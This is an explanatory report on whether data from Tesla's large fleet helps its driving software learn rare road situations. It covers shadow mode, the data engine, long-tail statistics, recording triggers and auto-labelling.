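# Whether data from millions of cars closes the gaps in how driving software sees rare situations

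## The claim that a large fleet can teach cars to handle rare situations

Tesla sells electric cars with cameras facing in every direction and software that can steer, accelerate and brake while the owner supervises. Since 2016 the company has argued that its fleet gives it an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. Because millions of its cars are on the road, they should encounter rare situations, such as an overturned truck or a loose horse, long before a competitor's few hundred test vehicles do. The cars send recordings of these situations to Tesla, which trains its software on them and sends the improved version back to the fleet.

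Cars have been able to follow a lane on a clear highway for about a decade. The main remaining obstacle to a car that needs no driver is the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter, so it is important whether this loop works for them. Tesla's fleet is also an unusually large and long test of a widespread idea in machine learning, that enough varied data will make a system robust.

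*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, puts the number of cars with Tesla's most advanced driver assistance at about 2.4 million. A fleet of that size should meet serious hazards early and often. Yet some types of crash, such as driving under a trailer that crosses the road, happened again years after the first case, on newer hardware and software. Lambert's *Tesla's record month* (2026) reports a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. Because this is a count rather than a rate, it can rise when more people use the software for more miles, even if each mile gets safer.

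### Perception, labels and supervision

Perception is the part of driving software that turns sensor readings into a description of the road, vehicles and people around the car. A camera image is a grid of numbers that give the brightness at each point. The software has to use eight video streams of such images to work out where the lane lines run, which objects are nearby, how far away they are and where there is room to drive. In the classic design, a separate planning program then uses that description to choose a path, so it won't brake for a truck that the description leaves out.

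Tesla uses neural networks for this work. Andrej Karpathy, who then led the company's neural-network team, explained them to investors in April 2019 (*Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*). A network consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The strengths start out random, so an untrained network shown a picture of an iguana may put most of its probability on "boat". Training requires a label, the right answer supplied with the picture. For every connection, an algorithm works out which small change would raise the probability of "iguana" and lower the probability of other answers, then makes those changes. After millions of repetitions on a large labelled collection, the network usually gives the right answer for new pictures too, if they resemble the ones it was trained on.

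A person can learn to recognize a Japanese spaniel from one photograph, but Karpathy said a network needs thousands, with different poses, lighting and backgrounds. The network also learns whatever regularities those examples happen to contain. In his example, engineers who ask the fleet for random images get mostly straight highway, and a network trained on them may predict straight lane lines on a curving residential street. Karpathy said "the only tool in the toolbox that we have is labeled data," so engineers can't simply tell the network that the paint matters and the tree beside the road does not.

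So the collection has to cover the range of what cars encounter, and size alone does not guarantee that. It helps to think of coverage in terms of configurations, each a combination of object, angle, lighting, speed and surroundings. For example, a white trailer seen side-on at noon and the same trailer at dusk, half hidden by the crest of a hill, are two configurations of one hazard.

This report refers throughout to two Tesla products, Autopilot and FSD (Supervised). Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. FSD, short for "Full Self-Driving", also handles city streets, including turns and traffic lights. In January 2026 Tesla stopped including Autopilot on new Model 3 and Model Y orders in North America, so buyers there who want lane-keeping must subscribe to FSD, according to Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind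 FSD subscription* (2026). Despite their names, both products only assist the driver, who must watch the road and remains responsible. California's DMV ruled in December 2025 that Tesla had used the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly, according to its release *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

Supervised miles measure the software and the human driver together, because the driver can grab the wheel in time to prevent a crash that the software alone might have caused. Only driverless miles measure the software by itself. Tesla's public figures do not always separate the two. In December 2026, the company announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it did not make clear whether the total included supervised driving.

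### What "the software" was, year by year

"Tesla's software" refers to several quite different systems. Cars built from October 2014 had a forward camera and a radar, and a vision chip from the Israeli supplier Mobileye identified objects in the camera's images. Autopilot became available on these cars in October 2015. In September 2016, Tesla announced in a post reproduced by Electrek that the radar, which had only supplemented the camera, would become a primary sensor.

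A month later Tesla started almost from scratch with new hardware. In its announcement of 19 October 2016, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016), Tesla promised that every new car would have eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors, a forward radar and a much faster computer running a "Tesla-developed neural net". The new cars lacked automatic emergency braking, lane holding and active cruise control, which the older cars had, until Tesla had calibrated the new system on "millions of miles of real-world driving". Owners of older cars could not get the new equipment because Tesla considered the retrofit impractical.

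In 2019 Tesla replaced the Nvidia computer in its cars with one of its own design. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in a Lex Fridman Podcast episode, *Elon Musk*, that the new computer could process about ten times as much. Tesla then dropped radar from North American Model 3 and Model Y cars starting in May 2021 and from the Model S and Model X starting in February 2022, though cars for other markets kept it for a time, Motor Authority reported. The change again brought a temporary step back, with Tesla warning buyers of limits on some Autopilot features at first, according to Electrek. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, the computer scientist Kilian Weinberger said the reasoning was that cameras are cheap enough to put on every car, and every car then collects data.

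FSD version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, went further by replacing most of Tesla's hand-written planning code for city driving with an end-to-end network, a single trained system that learns to turn camera images into driving commands. Such a network learns largely from video of human driving, with the driver's steering and braking as the labels. By August 2026 the latest release was version 14.3.7. In *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (2026), Lambert described one owner's report that this version failed to stop at an active railway crossing. This is a single driver's account, but railway crossings are a common part of the road.

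Given this history, if a type of crash appeared in 2016 and again years later, the second car was probably running a different program, so the repetition does not show that one network failed to learn from its examples. It still counts against the broader claim, which was about the company's growing stock of data. Engineers can train a new network on old video, and if that video contained what a network needed to learn, the new one should have learned it.

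### The claim in Tesla's words

In July 2016, *Master Plan, Part Deux* set out Tesla's aim to develop self-driving ten times safer than manual driving "via massive fleet learning" (Musk, 2016). Musk expected worldwide regulatory approval to take something like 6 billion miles (he has since spoken of ten billion for driving without supervision) and said that fleet learning was running at just over 3 million miles a day. At that pace, 6 billion miles would have taken about 2,000 days, or five and a half years. The plan uses miles both to train the software and as evidence for regulators, without separating the two. Another mile of empty highway can be good evidence but teach the software almost nothing.

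The first detailed example, quite unlike the later ones, came that September with the radar update. Radar produces false alarms. The concave bottom of a soda can reflects like a large obstacle, and an overhead sign on a rising road appears to be in the car's path. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) quotes Tesla's remedy at length. Cars would record the position of signs, bridges and other stationary objects without acting on them. Each car would "silently compare" when it would have braked with what its driver did, and upload the result. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add its location to a whitelist. Once false alarms became rare, cars would begin to brake gently on radar alone, building up to full force when the estimated chance of a collision reached about 99.99%.

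Fortune (2016) reported that Musk said it was "very likely" this update would have saved the driver who died in May 2016 when his car hit a truck trailer crossing a Florida highway. The argument is reasonable but indirect. A list of locations holds no information about a truck, which has no fixed location, but the list could remove enough false alarms to let the car brake for an object that the camera had missed. The system also learns nothing about one bridge from a safe pass under another. Fleet learning here meant making a map, and the whitelist had no use in a car without radar.

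Shadow mode, announced in October 2016, applied the same comparison to driving as a whole. The software would run silently in customers' cars and log when it might have avoided or caused an accident. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reports that Musk presented this chiefly as a way to persuade regulators with a statistically significant body of data. By early 2018 the emphasis had moved towards development, and Tesla planned to use customer data for much of what other companies did with test fleets. In a letter to California's motor vehicle department, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla said that hundreds of thousands of customer cars were testing features in shadow mode and that it could draw on "billions of miles" of their driving. It also reported no autonomous test driving on California's public roads in the 2017 reporting year.

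The fullest statement came at Autonomy Day, an investor event on 22 April 2019. Karpathy described a cycle that Tesla calls the data engine. Engineers train a network on a first labelled collection and put it in the cars, sometimes only in shadow mode. The cars send back moments when the network seems to have gone wrong. The engineers then ask the fleet for many more images of the same kind, label them, retrain, redeploy and start again. (The cars do not learn on their own. The training happens at Tesla.)

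His worked example was a car with a bicycle on a rack. The network detected a car and a separate bicycle, which caused a problem for the planner because the bicycle would not move independently of the car. Tesla collected similar pictures from the fleet, had people label each as a single car, and retrained the network, after which detection improved. The example shows the loop working, but on an easy case, because the engineers already knew about the error and exactly what to look for, and bicycles on racks are not very rare. Karpathy's closing slide showed much rarer situations, including cars lying on their roofs and cars in mid-air. His central claim there was that the rate of progress is "proportional to how often you encounter these situations in the wild", and that Tesla encounters them far more often than anyone else.

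In the podcast interview, Musk said that about 400,000 Teslas had the full set of sensors, guessed that other companies had no more than 5,000 comparable cars, and concluded that Tesla had "99% of all the data". He based that percentage on the number of cars, but Tesla's share of useful recordings depends on what the cars keep and send. He also expected robotaxis with nobody inside in 2020, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes*. In late 2026, customers using FSD (Supervised) still had to watch the road.

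### Six links that can each fail

Karpathy's proportionality holds only if everything goes well after a car encounters a rare event. At least six steps separate that encounter from a lower crash rate, and the discussion below follows them roughly in order.

1. The fleet meets the situation. It has to do so in enough different configurations to teach a network something general, which is a good deal more than once.

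2. The car flags it. Cars cannot send all their video, so a trigger, a rule or small model in the car, has to pick out the moment. A driver taking over is an obvious signal. But a network can miss an object without registering any doubt, in front of a driver who does not react either. NHTSA found something close to this in the poor-visibility crashes it reviewed, where FSD did not detect that glare or airborne matter had impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

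3. The recording reaches Tesla and gets the right label. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes with FSD engaged in a uniform way, and the regulator believes that some crashes may have gone unreported as a result. If a crash can slip past, a near miss presumably can too.

4. Training on the recording reduces the error. The network has to improve on configurations outside the new examples as well as on the examples themselves.

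5. The fix reaches the cars without breaking something else. A network that brakes more readily for trailers may also brake for bridges. Distribution can be murky as well. Tesla began work in June 2024 on an update to the software that detects impaired cameras, and in March 2026 NHTSA still had no information on when the update had gone out or which cars had it.

6. Crashes fall. A real improvement may address only a small part of the problem, or drivers may pay less attention as the software gets better. By Tesla's own analysis, the camera update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes that NHTSA had identified.

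Losses at each step multiply. For illustration, if 90% of the situations that reach each of the first five steps get through it, about 59% (0.9⁵) end up as working fixes. Repeating the loop will catch some of the situations that were lost by chance, but not those lost for a reason that persists. For example, if a trigger never fires for a certain kind of error, adding more cars with the same trigger will not help.

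## How often a fleet meets rare situations

Tesla's advantage is easiest to calculate at the start of the loop, where a car has to meet the rare situation. If a kind of situation occurs on average once every r miles, a fleet that drives M miles should meet it about M/r times. Each mile has a probability of 1/r of containing the situation, so the chance that M miles contain none is (1 − 1/r)^M, which is very close to exp(−M/r) when r is large. A fleet that drives r miles therefore has a 37% chance of never meeting the situation, and it has to drive about 3r miles to reduce that chance to 5%.

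In May 2026, Tesla owners had driven a total of 10.03 billion miles with FSD (Supervised) engaged, and the total was growing by about 29 million miles a day, according to Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack 'Safe Unsupervised' FSD*. The pace has since risen. Jin (2026), in *«Вояджер-1» почти за 50 лет пролетел расстояние, которое владельцы Tesla ежегодно проезжают*, cites a figure from the Tesla investor Sawyer Merritt of about 13.7 billion miles a year, or 37.5 million a day. In November, Tesla said owners had driven more than 27.5 billion kilometres (about 17.1 billion miles) with its assisted driving, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026). If that total counts the same kind of miles as the May figure, owners averaged about 38 million miles a day between the two dates.

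Cars can also record while their owners drive by hand. Tesla says manually driven Teslas cover over 30 billion miles a year in the United States, more than twice the worldwide FSD mileage. The table shows the expected number of encounters in one year.

| The situation occurs once in | FSD at 29 million miles a day | FSD at 38 million miles a day | FSD at 38 million, plus manual US driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
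| 10 million miles | 1,059 | 1,387 | 4,387 |
| 100 million miles | 106 | 139 | 439 |
| 1 billion miles | 11 | 14 | 44 |
| 10 billion miles | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 100 billion miles | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

For comparison, a test fleet of 300 cars that each drive 200 miles a day covers about 22 million miles a year. At that rate, it would encounter a once-in-100-million-mile event about every four or five years, while Tesla's customers encounter one every few days. Karpathy was right that Tesla encounters such situations far more often than a company with a small fleet.

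The rare situations in the bottom rows can add up to a substantial risk. Human drivers have a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles, the figure used in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022). If a car always crashed fatally in one kind of situation that occurs once in 10 billion miles, those crashes would equal only 1% of the human rate. A hundred such kinds would match the human rate, even though the FSD fleet meets each kind only about once a year.

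The formula also treats all miles alike. Only 37% of the FSD miles in the May total were in cities, so the fleet would meet a hazard that occurs once in 100 million city miles about 51 times a year rather than 139. It would meet hazards confined to a few countries even less often. Jin reports that owners in the Netherlands, Estonia, Belgium, Lithuania and Denmark had together driven just over 50 million kilometres with FSD by July. If those countries share a local hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles, there is a 73% chance that no car there had met it while using FSD. Encounters also come in clusters. One ice storm can produce dozens of nearly identical recordings in an afternoon, which are much less useful for training than the same number spread over many storms.

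### Coverage of configurations

A hundred recordings of a hazard can still leave out most of its configurations. For example, an encounter with a trailer crossing the road can be described by six attributes: the trailer's angle, its colour, the light, the background, the car's speed, and how much of the trailer is out of sight. If each attribute has five possible values, there are 5^6 = 15,625 combinations. At the May pace of 106 encounters a year, the fleet would cover at most 0.7% of them in a year and would need at least 147 years to see them all. Two more attributes with five values each would raise the number of combinations to 390,625.

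Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Liu and Feng cite a standard result that learning a function of d variables to within an error ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^d evaluations on a grid, if all we know about the function is that it cannot change faster than some fixed rate. With d = 6 and ε = 0.2, that gives the same 15,625.

A network may not need to see every combination. It can learn what a white trailer looks like from some recordings and what dusk does to an image from others, then cope with a white trailer at dusk. Counting shows how far this can help. If the five values of each attribute are equally common and vary independently, each value, such as "dusk", appears in about 21 of the 106 recordings. Each of the 375 possible pairs of values appears about four times on average, and only about five pairs are absent. But 43% of the 2,500 possible triples are absent.

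A hundred recordings may be enough if each attribute affects the image independently of the others. They may be barely enough if failures come from pairs of attributes, such as a white trailer in front of a bright sky. If the network fails only when three or more attributes coincide, the recordings will often not include that combination, and may give no sign that it causes a failure. Other driving also helps, since cars pass thousands of parked trailers for every one that blocks the road. But the network may also learn from those parked trailers that a trailer seen side-on is usually out of the way.

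Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, gives several cases in which the combination of objects matters. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, and the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. In another, a construction worker holds a pole with the same sign, and the car should wait until the worker turns it round. Koopman points out in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that any reasonable collection of data contains people, poles and stop signs, but the right action depends on how they are combined. Combinations can also make perception fail. Koopman's slides for a 2018 NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy*, show a detector missing a person who stands next to a light pole.

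Generalisation is most reliable when the training data vary the attributes separately. If every recording of a crossing trailer at dusk comes from a flat, open road, the network cannot learn which of the two features matters. Generalisation is also more reliable when a new case falls within the range of the training data. Koopman contrasts a damp road, which falls somewhere between the dry and wet roads in a collection, with a frozen or flooded one, which lies well outside it. A network may still treat the damp road as simply dry or simply wet. For the flooded road, the training data may contain nothing relevant.

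### Koopman's heavy tail

The encounter table covers one kind of situation at a time, but a driverless car has to handle all of them safely. In the NASA slides, Koopman asks what a billion miles of testing would achieve for a car that meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles. He gives two examples with the same overall rate of surprises.

If there are 100 kinds of rare situation and each occurs once every 100 million miles, a fleet that drives a billion miles will meet each kind about ten times. Engineers may then be able to fix how the software handles all of them.

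In the other example, there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. A billion miles of driving reveals about 1% of them, or about a thousand. Engineers who fix all of these have fixed ten times as many faults as in the first example, but the average distance between surprises grows only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

Tesla has driven much further than the billion miles in the second example. The 17.1 billion miles to November 2026 would reveal about 16% of the kinds of rare situation, and fixing those would increase the distance between surprises to 1.19 million miles. Ten years of all Tesla driving at the present pace, including manual miles, would come to about 440 billion miles and reveal nearly 99% of the kinds. The benefit of those ten years depends almost entirely on how many examples a network needs. If a single encounter were always enough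 for a fix, surprises would then come only about once in 80 million miles. But if a fix takes ten recordings, only about 1.5% of the kinds would have that many.

Koopman built the example to make a point, and it relies on strong assumptions: all kinds are equally rare, each fix works perfectly, and no fix helps with any other kind. The last is the most doubtful, since a network that learns to brake for a mattress on the road probably also gets better at sofas. The slides have a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". In a heavy-tailed distribution, the rare kinds together make up a large part of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), which summarises Koopman's position paper, says only that a heavy tail "could" rule out reaching acceptable safety by simply driving, failing and fixing. It also accepts that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual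 situations will help.

By 2026 Koopman had grown more confident. He now holds that the number of edge cases is effectively infinite, that companies have learned this after spending tens of billions of dollars, and that retraining on a known failure sometimes does not fix it. He proposes that companies need to catch only enough edge cases that people will accept the remaining risk, which he thinks is easily a decade away, if it can be done at all. He says his essay is meant to convey intuition and is not mathematically rigorous, so it adds a judgement about the industry's experience more than new evidence about rare situations.

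### The chance that the next situation is new

Koopman's two examples differ in what statisticians call the missing mass, which is the probability that the next situation is of a kind not yet in the data. After a billion miles, the missing mass among surprises is about 0.005% in the example with 100 kinds and 99% in the one with 100,000.

Koopman could work this out because he had chosen the frequencies himself. Engineers with a pile of real recordings do not know the frequencies, and by definition they know nothing about the kinds they have never seen. They can still estimate the missing mass. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking during the war. The Good-Turing estimate is

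missing mass ≈ N₁/n,

where n is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once.

Suppose a team sorts 10,000 recordings of unusual situations into kinds and finds 600 kinds with only one recording each. The estimated chance that the next recording shows a new kind is 600/10,000, or 6%. This is because each recording is equally likely to have arrived last, and 6% of them would have looked new if they had, since no other recording is of the same kind. The team can't tell from this estimate how many kinds remain unseen, because the 6% could consist of fifty fairly rare kinds or fifty million extremely rare ones.

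The method works only if the recordings are a random sample of what cars will meet later, and recordings that cars select by their own rules are not. The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts the recordings. If "trailer across the road" counts as one kind, it will soon have many recordings, but if each of the 15,625 configurations counts separately, most of those that appear will appear once, and the estimated missing mass among trailer encounters will be close to 100%. Ideally, two recordings would count as the same kind if training on one fixes the network's errors on the other, but nobody can tell this from the video. Missing mass also measures only probability, so a small remainder may contain a large share of the fatal crashes.

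How fast the missing mass shrinks depends on the shape of the tail. A common model ranks the kinds of situation from most to least frequent and makes the probability of the kind with rank i proportional to i^(−b), with b greater than 1. When b is smaller, the frequencies fall more slowly and rare kinds make up more of the total. The hundred most common kinds account for about 99.4% of all situations at b = 2, but only about 72% at b = 1.25.

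The rate follows in two steps. After n observations, the data will include most kinds whose probability is above roughly 1/n, which means those up to a rank of about n^(1/b). All the kinds beyond rank i together have a probability of roughly i^(1−b), a formula that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, also use. Putting n^(1/b) in place of i gives

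missing mass ≈ constant × n^(−(b−1)/b).

At b = 2 the exponent is −1/2, so halving the missing mass takes four times the data. At b = 1.25 it is −1/5, and halving takes 2^5 = 32 times the data.

Starting from 17.1 billion miles and adding 38 million a day, Tesla's fleet would take less than four years to reach four times the data, the amount needed for a halving under one value. It would take about 38 years to reach 32 times the data, the amount needed under the other. If the yearly mileage doubled every year, the fleet would reach 32 times the data in under five years, but the next halving would again take 32 times as much. Needing a hundred recordings of each kind instead of one would leave the exponent unchanged, but would have roughly the same effect as having a hundredth of the data.

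### What is known about the real tail

So much depends on b, but the best-known arguments about the driving tail include no measurement of it. Koopman's frequencies are hypothetical. Liu and Feng describe the tail's consequences without estimating its shape. The value of 1.25 comes from the two essays by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which supplied the vision chip for the first Autopilot cars and now develops its own self-driving technology.

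*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gets b = 1.25 by matching its formula for learning from ambiguous labels, which gives slower progress than the missing-mass formula, to the rate at which large networks improve with data. That rate comes mainly from language models, and the value of b was not estimated from road data. The match is not very strong evidence, because the companion essay likens natural language to b = 2, and at b = 2 the same formula predicts much faster improvement than language models show. A value of 1.25 for driving is possible, but so are values well above it.

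Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, of Mobileye, also disagree with Koopman about whether anyone could list the situations in the tail. They describe the tail as hay in a larger haystack, an enormous number of situations that are each very improbable but together dominate the risk. They still call it "enumerable" for anyone with good enough tools for describing scenes, and name types of situation such as passengers spilling out of a bus or an aeroplane on the road. Koopman thinks the list has no practical end, partly because so many entries are local. His examples include chairs that people use to reserve parking spaces, families walking to worship on a Friday evening, and students who dash across a busy road from their bus just before a lecture.

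Part of this disagreement is about what counts as one kind of situation. "Pedestrians near a bus" is a single entry on a list, and a fleet will quickly collect examples of it. But if a network handles adults near a bus in daylight and misses a child in a yellow raincoat among red reflections, that entry contains at least two kinds for training. So b depends as much on the software as on the road. A network that generalises better merges many small kinds into fewer large ones, which makes the tail lighter without any more driving. New vehicles, road layouts and habits also keep adding kinds, so the missing mass can rise again after it has fallen, and old recordings slowly lose some of their value.

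Tesla is well placed to settle the question. It could take a random sample of driving, group together failures that a single fix would cover, and plot how often a new kind of failure appears as mileage increases. If new kinds quickly became rare, that would support Tesla's case far better than its total mileage does.

### Liu and Feng's curse of rarity

Henry Liu and Shuo Feng of the University of Michigan argue that rarity would also make it harder for driving software to learn from a fleet's recordings, even if the fleet had met every kind of situation. Their argument concerns the gradient, the set of small adjustments that a training step makes to a network's connections. The training program estimates the gradient by averaging over a batch of examples, and a noisy average can push the network in the wrong direction.

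Liu and Feng divide the examples into normal ones and critical ones, such as crashes and near misses, and write ρ for the critical share. They compare two ways of estimating the gradient from the same n examples. One averages over everything. The other sets the contribution of every normal example to zero and keeps only the critical ones. They assume that normal driving adds nothing to the gradient on average, because its pushes in different directions cancel out. Both methods then give the right answer on average, but the normal examples still add noise. Under a further assumption, that the squared size of an example's gradient has nothing to do with whether the example is critical, they prove that

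variance with all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance with critical examples only.

If one example in a million is critical, averaging over all examples gives at least a million times the variance of averaging over only the critical ones. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so matching that precision would take at least a million times as many.

The two assumptions are hard to reconcile. Liu and Feng defend the one about size by pointing to the beginning of training, when the connections are still random and every example produces a gradient of about the same size. But at that stage the network is still learning from ordinary driving what roads, cars and people look like, so the average gradient from normal scenes is far from zero. It approaches zero only later, when the network has learned what it can from those scenes, and by then it usually makes small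 errors on normal scenes and large ones on strange scenes. If gradients on normal examples are by then a hundred times smaller than on critical ones, their squares are 10,000 times smaller, and the noise penalty drops from about a million to about a hundred, which is still a serious handicap. Ambiguous labels, the subject of Mobileye's analysis, would make it worse by keeping the gradients on normal scenes large.

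The theorem is partly encouraging for Tesla. Unlike Koopman's argument, it does not depend on how many kinds of situation exist, and it suggests a remedy, which is to train on the critical examples and leave out most of the rest. A fleet that picks out unusual moments is trying to do this. Liu and Feng warn that the critical examples are difficult to pick out. Crashes alone are not enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing. Even in a recording of a crash, the seconds before anything went wrong may contain nothing useful. If one mile in a million is critical, Tesla also has to find about 38 critical miles among the 38 million that the FSD fleet drives each day.

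## How Tesla's cars choose which moments to send for training

Tesla's fleet records far too much for the company to collect everything and search it later for those 38 miles. In *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI team, gave the amount as "500 years of driving", more than Tesla could ever store. He didn't say over what period, but a day would be about right. FSD miles worldwide and manual miles in the United States now total about 120 million a day, or roughly 460 years of driving at an average of 30 miles an hour.

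A training set that Tesla presented in 2021 held a million ten-second videos and took up 1.5 petabytes (1.5 million gigabytes). At that rate, 500 years of driving would fill about 2,400 petabytes. Zheng and Tian (2022), in *Robots, self-driving technology, and supercomputing centers*, put all the video Tesla had accumulated by then at 30 petabytes. So software in the car has to discard nearly all the video before anyone at Tesla has looked at it.

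### One turn of the data engine

The data engine depends on detecting the network's failures. *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019* gives the example of a network that draws lane lines badly in tunnels. Cars send in images from moments when the network's output looks uncertain or the driver takes over, and some of those moments happen in tunnels. Before collecting more tunnel images from the fleet, engineers add these to a permanent test set so they can check whether each retrained network fixes the problem.

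To find more scenes like the bicycle carried on a car, the engineers searched using a few pictures of the error. In a similar search, Tesla sent the fleet a detector for partly hidden stop signs and got tens of thousands of new examples, according to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*.

The best-documented use of the data engine is the project that removed radar from the cars, leaving cameras alone to supply the distance and speed of other vehicles. Karpathy described the work at a computer-vision conference in June 2021. The team went through seven rounds in shadow mode, as TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports, and spent four months developing its triggers. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* (2021) puts the number of triggers at 221, all written by hand. The result was the set of a million videos, with six billion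 labelled objects.

The data is less varied than those totals suggest. Six billion labels in a million videos is 6,000 per ten-second video, so the count must include the same car repeatedly in successive frames. Played end to end, the videos would last less than four months. If the triggers had contributed equally, each would have supplied about 4,500 clips, which is plenty for "cars entering a tunnel" but few for a situation with thousands of configurations. Karpathy told the conference that with a large, clean and diverse dataset and a large network, "success is guaranteed", but the dataset's diversity depends mostly on the triggers.

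### What sets off a recording

Some triggers detect disagreement between two measurements of the same thing. In the 2021 project, a car could flag a moment when the camera and the radar gave different results, or when two cameras did. Triggers can also compare frames over time, since a truck that disappears from one frame and returns in the next has probably been there all along. These triggers work without anyone knowing in advance what the network gets wrong, but they need a second measurement, and the cars Tesla later built without radar lacked one of the best.

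Other triggers respond to the driver's actions. If the driver takes over from the software, the software may have been about to make a mistake. Hard braking is a useful sign even when the owner is driving manually, particularly if the software had classified the road ahead as clear.

A car can also check a prediction against what happened next. Karpathy's 2019 example was a network that predicts when a vehicle in a neighbouring lane is about to cut in. In shadow mode, it sometimes predicted a cut-in when a car only drifted towards the line, and sometimes missed a real one. Either mistake triggered an upload. Tesla repeated the cycle until the balance of false alarms and misses was acceptable, then let the network affect the driving.

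Finally, a trigger can look for a kind of scene, such as a tunnel entrance or a car with something on its roof, whether or not the software has made a mistake. This works only if engineers have thought of the scene and the car can recognize it.

### A small classifier inside the car

Recognizing a scene normally takes a large network and a large labelled collection, which is exactly what Tesla lacks for a rare situation. Karpathy (2025), in *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, a European patent that Tesla applied for in 2019, gets round this by reusing the network that already runs in the car. As that network processes an image, each of its layers turns the output of the layer before into a new list of numbers, called features. Features in the later layers tend to correspond to things like wheels, road edges or arches. The trigger takes the features f₁, f₂, … from one of these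 layers and combines them into a score:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that, for example, pictures of tyres lying in the road score high and other pictures score low. The car keeps the recording if the score is above a threshold. Because the large network already does most of the image processing, the patent suggests that 100 to 1,000 examples can be enough to train the classifier. Tesla can send the classifier to cars without changing their driving software. In one of the patent's examples, cars start collecting pictures of cobbled streets within minutes.

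The patent adds conditions that save bandwidth and avoid duplicates. A trigger might fire at most once every 30 minutes, or only at dawn and dusk. A car might store 50 to 100 classifiers but run only 20 to 40 at a time, rotating through them. These are possibilities, so Tesla's actual settings may differ. According to Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*, cars collect clips for fleet learning "only in limited scenarios", and each clip may be several megabytes.

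The threshold matters most for rare events. Suppose a hazard occurs once in 100 million miles, and its classifier detects one encounter in five and raises a false alarm once every 100,000 miles. These rates are invented, but a classifier that achieved them would be fairly good. Over 38 million FSD miles a day, the fleet would send 380 false alarms a day and one real clip about every 13 days, so Tesla would have to sort through about 5,000 clips to find each real one. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more real encounters, starting with those that least resemble the original examples, which are often the most useful for training.

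### Labelling with hindsight

Clips must be labelled after they arrive. By 2021 Tesla had more than 1,000 people labelling them, but they could not keep up with what the networks needed. Software could do the labelling instead, but Full Stack Economics' *Tesla is finally getting serious about self-driving* points out that this looks circular, because software that could label the images accurately could simply drive the car.

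Auto-labelling avoids the circle because the software at Tesla can be much larger than the software in the car, take much longer, and use the later part of the recording. The cut-in network, for example, has to learn from the moments before a cut-in. The cars sent recordings in which a vehicle had changed lanes, and Tesla's software went back through each one and added labels to the earlier frames, such as "will cut in after 1.3 seconds". Tesla could label about half a million images this way without anyone drawing on them.

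The same method works for objects. A car on the road has to estimate another vehicle's speed from past frames, while software with the whole recording can measure where the vehicle went next. At Tesla's AI Day in 2021, Elluswamy showed pedestrians passing behind parked cars. The recording also showed them coming out on the other side, so the labelling software could join the two parts of their path and mark where they were while hidden. The system's clips last from 45 seconds to a minute and include video and the car's own motion and location.

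In one case, a truck dropped snow in front of the cameras and the network lost track of the vehicle ahead. The fleet sent similar clips, and Tesla auto-labelled 10,000 of them within a week. Elluswamy said labelling them by hand would have taken several months. The team did the same for about 200 conditions. By then the radar project had produced more than 10 billion labels from 2.5 million clips.

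Several cars can contribute to one label. Elluswamy (2023), in *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote* showed different Teslas' trips through one place combined into a single three-dimensional reconstruction. Larger networks then found the lanes and traffic lights in it, and Tesla used the results to train the network in the cars. This works very well for roads, which stay put between trips, but not for something like a loose horse, which will be gone before the second car arrives.

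Hindsight also can't correct an error that lasts for the whole recording. Later frames provide the right label for a trailer that is hard to see at 150 metres and obvious at 30, but if glare hides it until the end of the clip, the labelling software may miss it too. Elluswamy said in 2021 that when hundreds of pedestrians crossed a road, the software also had trouble matching people from one frame to the next and could produce wrong speeds. He recommended simulation for such scenes.

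### Parked cars at junctions

Tesla presented a complete example at AI Day 2022, in which the software has to determine whether a car standing at the entrance to a junction is waiting to move or parked. The computer scientist Dave Touretzky (2022), in *notes from Tesla's AI Day*, describes one instance in which a Tesla's owner was driving by hand with the software running in the background. The software would have slowed down and yielded, but the driver recognized that the other car was empty and drove past. The system recorded the difference between the driver's action and what the software would have done.

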